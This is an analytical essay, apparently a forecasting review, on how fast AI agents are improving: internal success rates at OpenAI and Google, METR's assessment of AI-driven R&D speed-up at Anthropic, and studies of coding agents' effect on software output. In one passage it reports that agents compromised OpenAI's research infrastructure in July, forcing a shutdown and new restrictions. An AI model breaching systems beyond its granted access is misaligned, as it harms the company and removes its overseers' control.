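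The top and bottom of the table differ by 2.4 in log-odds, which is 13 to 16 months of progress at the pace of March to October. An engineer who writes inference code and a colleague who mostly watches training runs could therefore both be right even if they have very different opinions of the same agent.

### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google

Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model, but the chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend. In November, Naam used both companies' data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work.

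He put agents' 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He had already adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards because some failures come from ambiguous or impossible requests or from errors in the tools an agent uses.

Naam then compared these figures with predictions based on the benchmarks, using the rule of thumb that converts ECI points into doublings of METR's horizon. The predicted 80% horizons were roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times its figure) and roughly six hours for Google (41 times its figure). *AI 2027*, the 2025 scenario from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, was off by a factor of more than 100.

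A gap of this size doesn't by itself imply slow progress in 2027. A factor of 33 is five doublings, which take 20 months if horizons double every four months. Naam accepts that even a hundredfold gap can close in about seven doublings, so his case for a gradual year depends on his other claim, that the gap is widening. He found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

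The gap in levels was less surprising. *Where's my ten minute AGI*, an earlier Epoch AI essay, had argued that demanding higher reliability could shrink a one-hour horizon by more than a factor of ten. Naam's claim about growth is newer and matters more for a forecast.

### The same data at different success rates

OpenAI's figures are also evidence of fast growth. In March agents finished 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and in October they finished 35% of tasks twice as long. So the length of task they finish 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months, whatever curve one fits to the data.

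The following rough calculation, which is this reference's own, estimates by how much. In March, doubling the length of a task lowered the log-odds of success by 0.69, the difference between 23% and 13%. In October it lowered them by only 0.46. Over the same seven months, the log-odds rose by 1.05 on the shorter tasks and 1.28 on the longer ones. Dividing the gain over time by the loss per doubling gives the number of doublings:

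- The smallest gain divided by the largest loss is 1.05 / 0.69 = 1.5 doublings, or one every 4.6 months.
- The largest gain divided by the smallest loss is 1.28 / 0.46 = 2.8 doublings, or one every 2.5 months.

METR's figure of 3.6 months is in the middle of this range. On this evidence, agents are improving about as fast inside OpenAI as on METR's benchmark.

The range isn't just uncertainty, because the growth rate really does depend on the success rate. Treat the two groups of tasks as typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, draw a straight line in log-odds through each month's two points, and read off the horizons:

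| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 5.7 hours | 39 hours | 2.5 months |
| 23% | 2.8 hours | 14 hours | 3.1 months |
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
| 46% | 1 hour | 2.8 hours | 4.6 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Naam's slow growth and METR's fast growth therefore both appear in the same four percentages. Agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. That makes the tasks that agents finish 25% of the time much longer, while those they finish 80% of the time lengthen only slightly.

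The last row is by far the weakest, because it extends the lines from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a quarter of an hour. If agents had finished 31% of the longest tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 32 minutes, and its doubling time about five months. Worse results on long tasks shouldn't imply a longer 80% horizon. The lines also cross at about eight minutes, which would mean that agents got worse at tasks shorter than that. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since his figure includes an upward adjustment and this one doesn't. He had monthly data, so his finding of slow growth doesn't depend on this extrapolation.

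The two readings lead to very different forecasts. If the log-odds of success for each task length keep rising at the same pace until December 2027, agents will finish about 87% of tasks in both groups, so their 80% horizon will be at least five or six hours. If the 80% horizon keeps doubling every 19 months, it will be 27 minutes. Neither forecast is sensible as it stands, because the first implies that agents will do six-hour tasks as reliably as three-hour ones, and the second is based on the weakest row of the table. But a forecaster who predicts that "the trend will continue" has to say whether the trend is for a fixed task length or a fixed success rate.

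### Why the 80% horizon may grow slowly

Naam's result could mean that agents are not becoming much more dependable. It could also come from tasks that no agent could have finished.

If 10% of the tasks researchers delegate are impossible for an agent, perhaps because the request is ambiguous or a tool is broken, the agent must succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Those are odds of 8 to 1. If the impossible share rises to 15%, the agent must succeed on 94% of the others, or odds of 16 to 1. On a curve about as steep as METR's, that change sets the 80% horizon back by 1.2 doublings, which is nearly five months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. The same change sets the 35% horizon back by less than three weeks.

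A constant share of hopeless tasks would shorten the 80% horizon but wouldn't slow its growth. A rise of a few percentage points in that share would be enough to hide a summer's progress. Naam says his conclusions hold up when he varies his adjustment for such tasks. That is convincing for the level of the horizon, since even doubling it would leave a 16-fold gap at OpenAI. It is less convincing for the trend from June to October, because METR's pace implies only about one doubling over that period.

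Those months were also unusual at OpenAI. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it uses for training, then restored it with significant new restrictions. Researchers had to rebuild their workflows. From 7 August, they could run Astra, the company's strongest model at the time, only in higher-security environments. Agents may well have failed more often because they lost access to things they needed. The effect on success rates is unknown, but a four-month trend that includes this disruption is a poor guide to the next twelve months.

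Researchers also have good reason to give agents tasks they will probably fail. If a job takes three hours by hand, and briefing an agent and checking its work takes ten minutes, delegating saves time on average if the agent succeeds more than 6% of the time. By mid-October, over two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least 16, according to iXBT. People who work like this will probably delegate many tasks that agents are unlikely to finish, and each failure lowers the measured success rate.

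Agents have to succeed more often to be worth using when their work is hard to check. TechRadar reports that apparently finished work at OpenAI can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. If checking takes an hour instead of ten minutes, an agent has to succeed on more than a third of three-hour jobs to save time. By that standard, agents weren't worth using on such jobs in March but were by October, even though their success rate was still far below 80%. This is one way steady progress can feel sudden to the people doing the work. Naam's 80% is the better threshold for work that nobody will check.

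### Researchers may be delegating different tasks

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents, so the rise in success could overstate or understate the improvement in capability.

Researchers may give harder tasks to agents that have done well, as people tend to do with colleagues. OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating more high-level tasks and more long ones. Grouping tasks by how long they would take a human corrects for length, but not for other kinds of difficulty. A two-hour task in October may be vaguer than one in March, or may depend more on the researcher's judgment. If so, agents improved more than the figures suggest.

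Researchers may also have learned which tasks agents are good at. Suppose agents always finish 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference coding tasks. If monitoring goes from a fifth of all tasks to three fifths, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 57% even though no agent has improved. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Between January and August, agents' output grew notably in technical help and monitoring runs, the two kinds of task with the highest success rates in the November report. OpenAI measured that growth in tokens across tasks of all lengths, so it isn't clear how much the mix changed among two-to-four-hour tasks.

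Monitoring could also partly explain why long tasks improved most. A person who watches a training run for six hours spends most of that time waiting. If the estimate of human time includes the waiting, monitoring counts as a long task even when it is easy, and more of it would raise the success rate for long tasks in particular. OpenAI could test this by publishing success rates for each combination of task length and kind of work, or by giving each new model the same set of old assignments.

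The mix of tasks would have to shift a lot to account for the whole rise. With the two kinds of task in the example, monitoring's share would have to grow by 43 percentage points to produce a gain of 23 points. It seems more likely that agents improved substantially, though the exact rate is uncertain. The headline 46% is also a share of the tasks researchers chose to delegate, not of all OpenAI research tasks of that length. If researchers don't delegate work they expect agents to fail at, agents could do a smaller share of all such tasks.

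### Whose hours the estimates refer to

The times Naam compares may not be equivalent, because METR's are for people new to a task and OpenAI's may be for specialists. Naam estimates that the difference is up to tenfold.

If OpenAI's estimates describe its own specialists, a task that takes them 16 minutes could take a METR contractor nearly three hours. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to about 3.3-fold, or seven months of progress at a four-month doubling time, and Google's gap would shrink to about eight months. If the estimates instead describe a competent newcomer, no correction is needed and the whole gap remains. The September report refers only to the time "a human" would take, which could mean either.

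Part of the gap also comes from the prediction that Naam tests, because the nine hours for OpenAI is extrapolated from ECI scores. METR measured an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is only 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. This comparison is a little unfair to Naam, because OpenAI's researchers had newer models by October. The gap at 50% success looks similar, since the working-week horizon from Kinniment and colleagues is 18 times the 2.2 hours in the table above. A ten-fold difference between experts and newcomers would explain most of either gap. The rest is small enough to attribute to messier instructions and stricter standards.

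None of this addresses the claim about growth. If experts are always ten times faster than newcomers, both horizons should still double at the same pace. The correction would slow the growth measured at OpenAI only if experts' advantage were larger on longer tasks.

### Companies that measure themselves

OpenAI and Google both collected these figures on their own agents. OpenAI also uses an AI agent to decide what counts as success. Such judges can overrate newer models, as the Center for AI Safety's did on freelance projects. If OpenAI's judge does the same, it overstates both the October success rates and the improvement since March.

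OpenAI's classifier may have an easier job, because a research session often contains evidence of the outcome, such as code that ran or a researcher who asked for corrections. Counting only tasks with a clear outcome makes each verdict more trustworthy, but it also leaves the success rate on the other tasks unknown. Suppose 30 out of 100 tasks have unclear outcomes and agents succeed on 46% of the other 70. The true rate could be anywhere from 32%, if every unclear task failed, to 62%, if they all succeeded. OpenAI described this exclusion in September. If it still applied in November, the share of unclear tasks would be as useful to know as the success rate.

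The company also had a target to meet. In autumn 2025 it announced the goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and its September report declared the goal achieved. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate. If we extend the October line in the calculation above to a task of three working days, agents finish about one in six without help. At that rate, agents "can" do such tasks but fail far too often to be left to do them alone.

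Naam's critique applies his own adjustment to the same self-reported data, so a flaw in the classifier would affect his conclusion as well as OpenAI's. He praises OpenAI for publishing so much and criticises Anthropic for not releasing data of similar detail and quality. For now, the dispute over real research tasks depends mainly on one company's records and a single chart from another. Outside reviewers could check the most doubtful part of this evidence with fairly little effort by grading a random sample of OpenAI's sessions, including those with unclear outcomes, and comparing their verdicts with the classifier's.

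## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

OpenAI's records show how often agents finish the research tasks people give them, but a company could delegate thousands of tasks without speeding up its research. METR tried to measure the speed of research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI is probably the main reason. This is the strongest evidence for a break in the trend, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

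### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free tokens, which they mostly used to analyse data. Zvi reproduces METR's list of the data they could see, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in each kind of training, records of how efficient algorithms had become, headcount, staff surveys, code output and spending on running agents. Anthropic held back a few items as too sensitive.

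According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the unreleased models included three codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. METR could therefore see progress that nobody outside the company could test.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. Many of the findings did. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and help other companies accelerate too.

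An outside group's reading of the data is more credible than a company's own word, but nobody else can fully check it. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal, and that much of the evidence the public can't see has several plausible interpretations. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team disagreed about some of that evidence.

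### The bend in October 2025

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers models the company hasn't released. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

METR and others have put several different numbers on the speed-up:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| AECI scores, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
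| AECI scores, METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| AECI scores, allowing for a one-off jump at Mythos (Ord) | about 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 |

The 95% interval mostly reflects the scatter of scores around the trend. It doesn't cover the choice of benchmarks, models or statistical method, which is why the alternative analyses give results as low as 1.1. But Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that almost every version of the analysis gave a result of around two.

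Two details of the method could make the bend look sharper than it was. If an analyst dates the bend by looking for the place where the scores turn upwards, some of the bend will be noise. A fair comparison also requires dating every model by the same event. If a company dates its old models by their release and its new ones by the end of training, say two months earlier, fourteen months of progress appear to fit into twelve, and a steady trend seems to speed up by 17%.

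### A single large model

Toby Ord has the most specific objection to the figure of 1.9. As Rodriguez reports, he points out that Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-off gain. Once he allows for that gain, the trend is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

The two figures are fairly consistent. At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in 1.9 years before. If the underlying rate was 1.4 times the old one, the jump accounts for the other half-year of progress. That is close to the three-to-six-month lead that Claude Mythos Preview seemed to have over earlier trends in the spring.

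METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before. This doesn't fully answer Ord, because compute can grow unevenly even when its average growth rate is steady. A company might train several models with modest amounts of compute and then one with much more, and its scores would jump in the month that the larger model finished training.

As Zvi argues, the unreleased models show that progress continued after Mythos. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's technical document for that model, had estimated a speed-up of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't launched. But Ord also thinks progress continued after the step, at a faster rate than before Mythos. Zvi and Ord disagree about how much faster, which matters for 2027 because Anthropic can't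 count on another training run that much larger than the last.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the benchmark trend wasn't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the evidence that Anthropic didn't redact. This is a fair account, since METR says the redacted evidence made it take a doubling more seriously. The best answer to Ord therefore depends on evidence he can't examine.

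### A slow start, or catching up

METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when the comparison includes every developer's models. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been unusually low, so that part of the later rise was catching up. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, in which case the comparison understates its progress.

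Progress that starts slow can speed up a lot without becoming unusually fast. Suppose the industry's best score rises by 15 points a year and Anthropic's had been rising by only 9. Speeding up by a factor of 1.9 would bring Anthropic to about 17 points a year, barely above the industry's rate. METR lists an unusually slow period from 2023 to 2025 among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration.

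OpenAI also has unreleased models and researchers who run many agents at once, but scores on its internal index have risen by 16.4 points a year, only 1.1 to 1.2 times the pace of the best public models. If AI roughly doubled progress wherever researchers used it heavily, OpenAI's internal scores should have started rising faster too.

This is the best public evidence against a general doubling, but it is far from decisive. The two companies run different versions of the index, and OpenAI's own earlier rate would be a better baseline than the industry's rate. OpenAI spent part of the summer rebuilding its research systems after its security incident. Anthropic may also have got more out of its agents than OpenAI did.

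The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check METR's result with public data. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result but was convinced by it. Public models can show whether Anthropic has improved faster than it did in the past, but they reveal little about the cause.

### An index of tasks that are easy to check

The AECI mostly measures tasks that are easy to verify and therefore easy to train on. Anthropic's models could improve twice as fast on the index without improving any faster at choosing a research direction or understanding what a client wants. For this reason, METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks".

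The index could also understate progress. METR found signs that the index had sometimes grown too slowly to reflect how much models were improving in the real world. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where benchmark scores haven't started rising much faster even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A benchmark can't measure that kind of progress if its hardest questions are too easy.

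The first of these errors seems more important for a forecast about agents in ordinary jobs. The freelance projects and company tasks that agents do worst on are messy, and METR's assessment has no comparable measure of them.

### How METR arrived at 80%

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It reached this estimate mainly by ruling out other causes and checking whether the timing fitted AI as the cause.

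Anthropic was using more computing power every year, but its training compute was growing no faster than before, so it couldn't explain why progress had sped up. According to Rodriguez, a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but couldn't explain why it had lasted so long. Meanwhile, Anthropic's use of AI kept growing. Progress also began to speed up at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours.

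Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly helps them do their own research faster and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far. One said that promising directions had emerged because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". This account is plausible because, if testing an idea takes an afternoon instead of two weeks, researchers can try ideas they would once have rejected as unlikely to work.

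Ruling out other causes works only if the list of them is complete, and much of the reasoning here is redacted. Several modest changes, such as slightly better data, a few good hires and a larger model, could also combine to produce the acceleration, even if none would be enough alone. METR calls its 80% figure substantially uncertain. It also thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Its claim is therefore that AI has since become the main cause, whether or not AI started the acceleration.

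On METR's central figures, progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and AI causes 80% of the increase. AI therefore adds about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and everything else adds about 0.2. Without AI, progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast, so one could reasonably say that AI by itself has not quite doubled the pace.

### What Anthropic had said

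That distinction matters because Anthropic has made a commitment tied to a doubling in the rate of progress. In Cotra's summary, Anthropic reaches the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy (its rules for handling dangerous capabilities) when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute this to AI doing research. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans by then to have much stronger protection against theft of its models and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development.

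In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had exceeded that. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

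METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it is plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant to give early warning.

Zvi cites the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 as estimating a speed-up of at least 1.5. The Haiku 5.5 card later gave an estimate of 1.7, and METR gave one of 1.9. These figures don't show that the speed-up grew from 1.5 to 1.9 in six weeks, because they are based on different sets of models and the 1.5 is only a lower bound. The private estimate from August was already close to two.

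Anthropic had a reason to exaggerate, since it was about to sell shares to the public and rapid progress attracts investors. But the August report described a smaller speed-up than the company's private figures supported, which is evidence that it wasn't exaggerating. Cotra reports that by early November, Anthropic had said in a filing for the share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez describes a later filing in which the company said it had crossed the threshold, based on both the current pace and what it expects from its next models. McCandlish also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of the speed-up in the weeks after METR's assessment.

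### The research that Claude "leads"

Anthropic also tracks how much of its research AI does. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a scale from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, "leads", AI can take a brief instruction and do most of a task from start to finish under human supervision. Claude led 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

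Even if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly, research would go only 1.35 times faster, so that share can't account for a doubling by itself. Most of any larger speed-up has to come from work that people and AI do together, as Anthropic's researchers told METR.

The share could still grow quickly. Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes plausibly near to full automation by the end of that year. Two simple extensions of the published figures show how loose such projections are:

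| Assumption, starting from 1% in February 2026 | Claude leads 50% | Share in December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Same gain in percentage points each month | February 2027 | 93% |
| Same gain in log-odds each month | October 2026 | over 99% |

Each line passes through only two measurements, and the tasks that Claude took over between February and August were probably the easiest to hand over. Anthropic also acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Even if the share were high, people would still be needed, since they supervise everything at AL4. If a researcher needs a day to check each result, Claude can lead nearly all the work and still spend most of the time waiting for the researcher.

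### Twelve times as productive

The most dramatic numbers in METR's assessment come from informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff. Those who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

Other estimates for 2026 are much lower:

| Period | Basis | Productivity relative to no AI |
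|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | A commentator's estimate for research engineering | 1.4 |
| By about April | The same commentator, for OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.6 |
| April to June | Kwa's calculation from Anthropic's code output | more than 2 |
| A few months before October | Anthropic staff using Mythos 5 | about 6 |
| October | Anthropic staff using the best internal model | about 12 |

The first two figures come from *My picture of the present in AI*. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2021 to 2024. He found that, under several standard economic models, this implies each researcher's output more than doubled. His result assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, but agents can easily write more lines than a task needs. Others at METR disagree with his modelling and his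 conclusion.

METR treats the Slack polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the company by the same amount. If AI makes someone 12 times faster at 70% of their job, they do the whole job only 2.8 times faster.

The question is also hard to answer accurately. Suppose a researcher used to test only the most promising of every ten ideas, and now tests all ten. They may well say they do ten times as much work, but the nine extra ideas looked less promising and might increase their discoveries by only 50%. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

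METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, partly because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. The rise from 6 to 12 is a little more informative than either figure alone, since similar people presumably exaggerate similarly each time. It suggests the newest models help noticeably more than Mythos 5 did, but it doesn't show that they help twice as much.

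### From a doubled pace to superintelligence

Cotra argues that doubling the overall pace of progress is a bigger change than it sounds, because it requires speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted report.

Her argument starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. If two quantities multiply, their exponential growth rates add. Let c be the growth rate of training compute and s that of algorithmic efficiency. To make the total grow a times as fast while c stays the same, algorithmic efficiency must grow

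a + (a − 1) · c/s

times as fast. When the total doubles its pace, this is 3 if the two rates were equal at the start, and 2.5 if algorithms were improving twice as fast as compute was growing. Cotra herself uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the doubling and about AI's share in it.

Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. The same steps give very different answers for other speed-ups:

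| Overall speed-up from AI | Algorithms must improve | Labour must rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast | 2.6 to 3.2-fold |
| 1.7 | 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast | 4.2 to 5.8-fold |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 times as fast | 6 to 9-fold |
| 3 | 4 to 5 times as fast | 16 to 25-fold |

Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Growth in staff and computing power used to make up for this, but Anthropic's human workforce still grows at about the old rate. AI therefore has to help more and more just to keep progress at twice the old pace. Cotra estimates that, after several months of this, the gain in labour must now be around ten-fold, as if everyone at Anthropic had ten days for each day outside. She stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

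She notes that 10-fold is surprisingly close to the staff's own 12-fold. The match adds little evidence, because polls this weak could easily have produced 6-fold or 20-fold, and because Ord's estimate of the speed-up would require only about a 3-fold gain in labour.

Her calculation can also be reversed to check whether AI caused the start of the acceleration. If AI made researchers 1.6 times as productive in the spring, algorithms improved 1.3 times as fast and overall progress was only 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast. Either the 1.6 estimate was much too low, or AI had little to do with the first half-year of Anthropic's acceleration. METR thinks other causes mattered in late 2025, which favours the second explanation, at least in part.

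Cotra claims that the speed-up could compound. In her naive extrapolation, this leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.

In Rodriguez's simplified numbers, Anthropic has just made two years of progress in one year, and the next two years' worth might take six months, the two after that three months, and the two after that six weeks. Since 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months adds up to 12, an unlimited amount of progress would fit into the year after October 2026. No real process does that, but the sum shows why the extrapolation runs to about a year.

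The result depends almost entirely on how much faster each round is than the last. If METR's doubling is right, these are the amounts of progress that Anthropic would make in the 14 months to December 2027, in years at the old rate:

| Time for each two years of progress, relative to the previous two | Progress by December 2027 |
|---|---|
| Half as long | unlimited by October 2027 |
| Three quarters as long | 3.5 years |
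| The same | 2.3 years |
| One and a half times as long | 1.6 years |

Forecasters could easily miss the difference between a steady doubling and modest compounding, which is about a year of progress. Only the first row leads to superintelligence by arithmetic alone, and a single measured doubling can't show which row applies. METR has one rate from before the bend and one from after it, but compounding requires the later rate to keep rising. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased further, but Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from judging how strong those signs are.

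Cotra's own point about easy discoveries also counts against compounding. If AI has to help more every month just to keep the pace at double, then even a constant doubled pace in 2027 assumes large productivity gains, and a rising pace needs larger ones. Cunningham and colleagues' condition requires a loop strength of 1, and even a ten-fold gain in labour falls short of that. Spread over the 16 or more ECI points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, such a gain gives a loop strength of at most 0.9, or 0.5 if labour counts for only half of research effort, though recent models may have strengthened the loop.

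METR looked for limits that might stop the process in the next 12 months and found none in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments. It isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. It sees further acceleration as a significant risk, and Rodriguez reports that METR can't rule out much faster progress within six months.

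The assessment changed some informed people's minds. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and now says he was seriously wrong. Shlegeris puts the chance that AI companies build superintelligence within a year at about one in three, so even he thinks Cotra's extrapolation will probably fail.

The extrapolation could also fail because people choose to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to improve its models more slowly. If Anthropic spent more of its computing power on safety work or held back its largest training runs, progress would fall below the extrapolated pace even if AI could have sustained it.

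If the halving pattern continues, Anthropic would make another two years' worth of progress by about April 2027, so its internal scores should show fairly early in the year whether the speed-up is compounding. METR may be better placed to report those scores this time. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes a separate agreement from October, which gives six METR employees access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data and certain details of how its models are built.

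## Agents in everyday use and in single large projects

Anthropic's researchers use models that the company hasn't released yet. Most other people who work with agents use released models at ordinary companies, on products that need to attract customers. Agents have greatly increased the amount of code these people write, but the amount of finished software has grown much less.

### A company that set out to double its output

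In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it is merged into the product. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

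The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. But some of that rise would have happened without AI. Developers had started using AI in different months, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting, then adjusted for the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. For example, if one developer's output rises by 50% while those coworkers' output rises by 10%, the estimated effect of AI is a 36% gain (1.5 / 1.1 ≈ 1.36).

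The researchers' main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026. Two other methods gave average effects of only 14% and 18% over the whole period, and neither is clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. AI probably raised output, but the amount is uncertain.

There is little sign that developers gamed the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, but it would have shrunk if they had split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

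Output rose gradually, by about 12% when a developer started using AI and to double its earlier level after about nine months. Developers may have needed that long to learn to use the tools, or the models may have improved in the meantime. To separate these explanations, he and his colleagues looked for a rise after each major model release, but they found an equally large rise after a fake release date in August 2025, when no new model came out. If learning is the main cause, an excellent agent released in autumn 2027 will have delivered only a small part of its benefit by December.

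### Reviewers could not keep up

The company's developers produced 3.1 times as many pull requests in total, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mainly by handing reviews to AI:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

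For every 100 pull requests before, there were now about 310. The number with written comments from a person rose from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more careful reviewing in total. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but weaker evidence against slower damage, such as code that nobody on the team understands. Similarly, in open-source software, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people working with AI were closed without explicit review.

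This company was close to a best case because it didn't limit how much developers could spend on AI. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, or from under $2 to about $19 per pull request. Even here, AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance.

### From lines of code to released software

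A pull request is only a step towards something people can use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also measured the later steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They looked at three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that do a task alone.

Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. A comparison with current non-adopters would have been misleading, because many of them were probably using AI privately. People might also adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would make any tool look helpful, so the researchers ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a check.

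For developers who had adopted all three generations, output was higher by these factors:

| Measure | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Part of the drop from 17.3 to 3.9 may just mean that AI writes longer code. The drop from 2.5 to 1.3 is more interesting, because those stages involve people reviewing changes, deciding what to build and launching it. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two matter equally at some stage of production, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

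output = (½·a⁻³ + ½·h⁻³)^(−1/3)

where a is the work AI supplies and h is human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling a raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%, and so does making it infinite. The equal weights are only for illustration, but they show how a sudden improvement in coding agents could leave releases almost unchanged.

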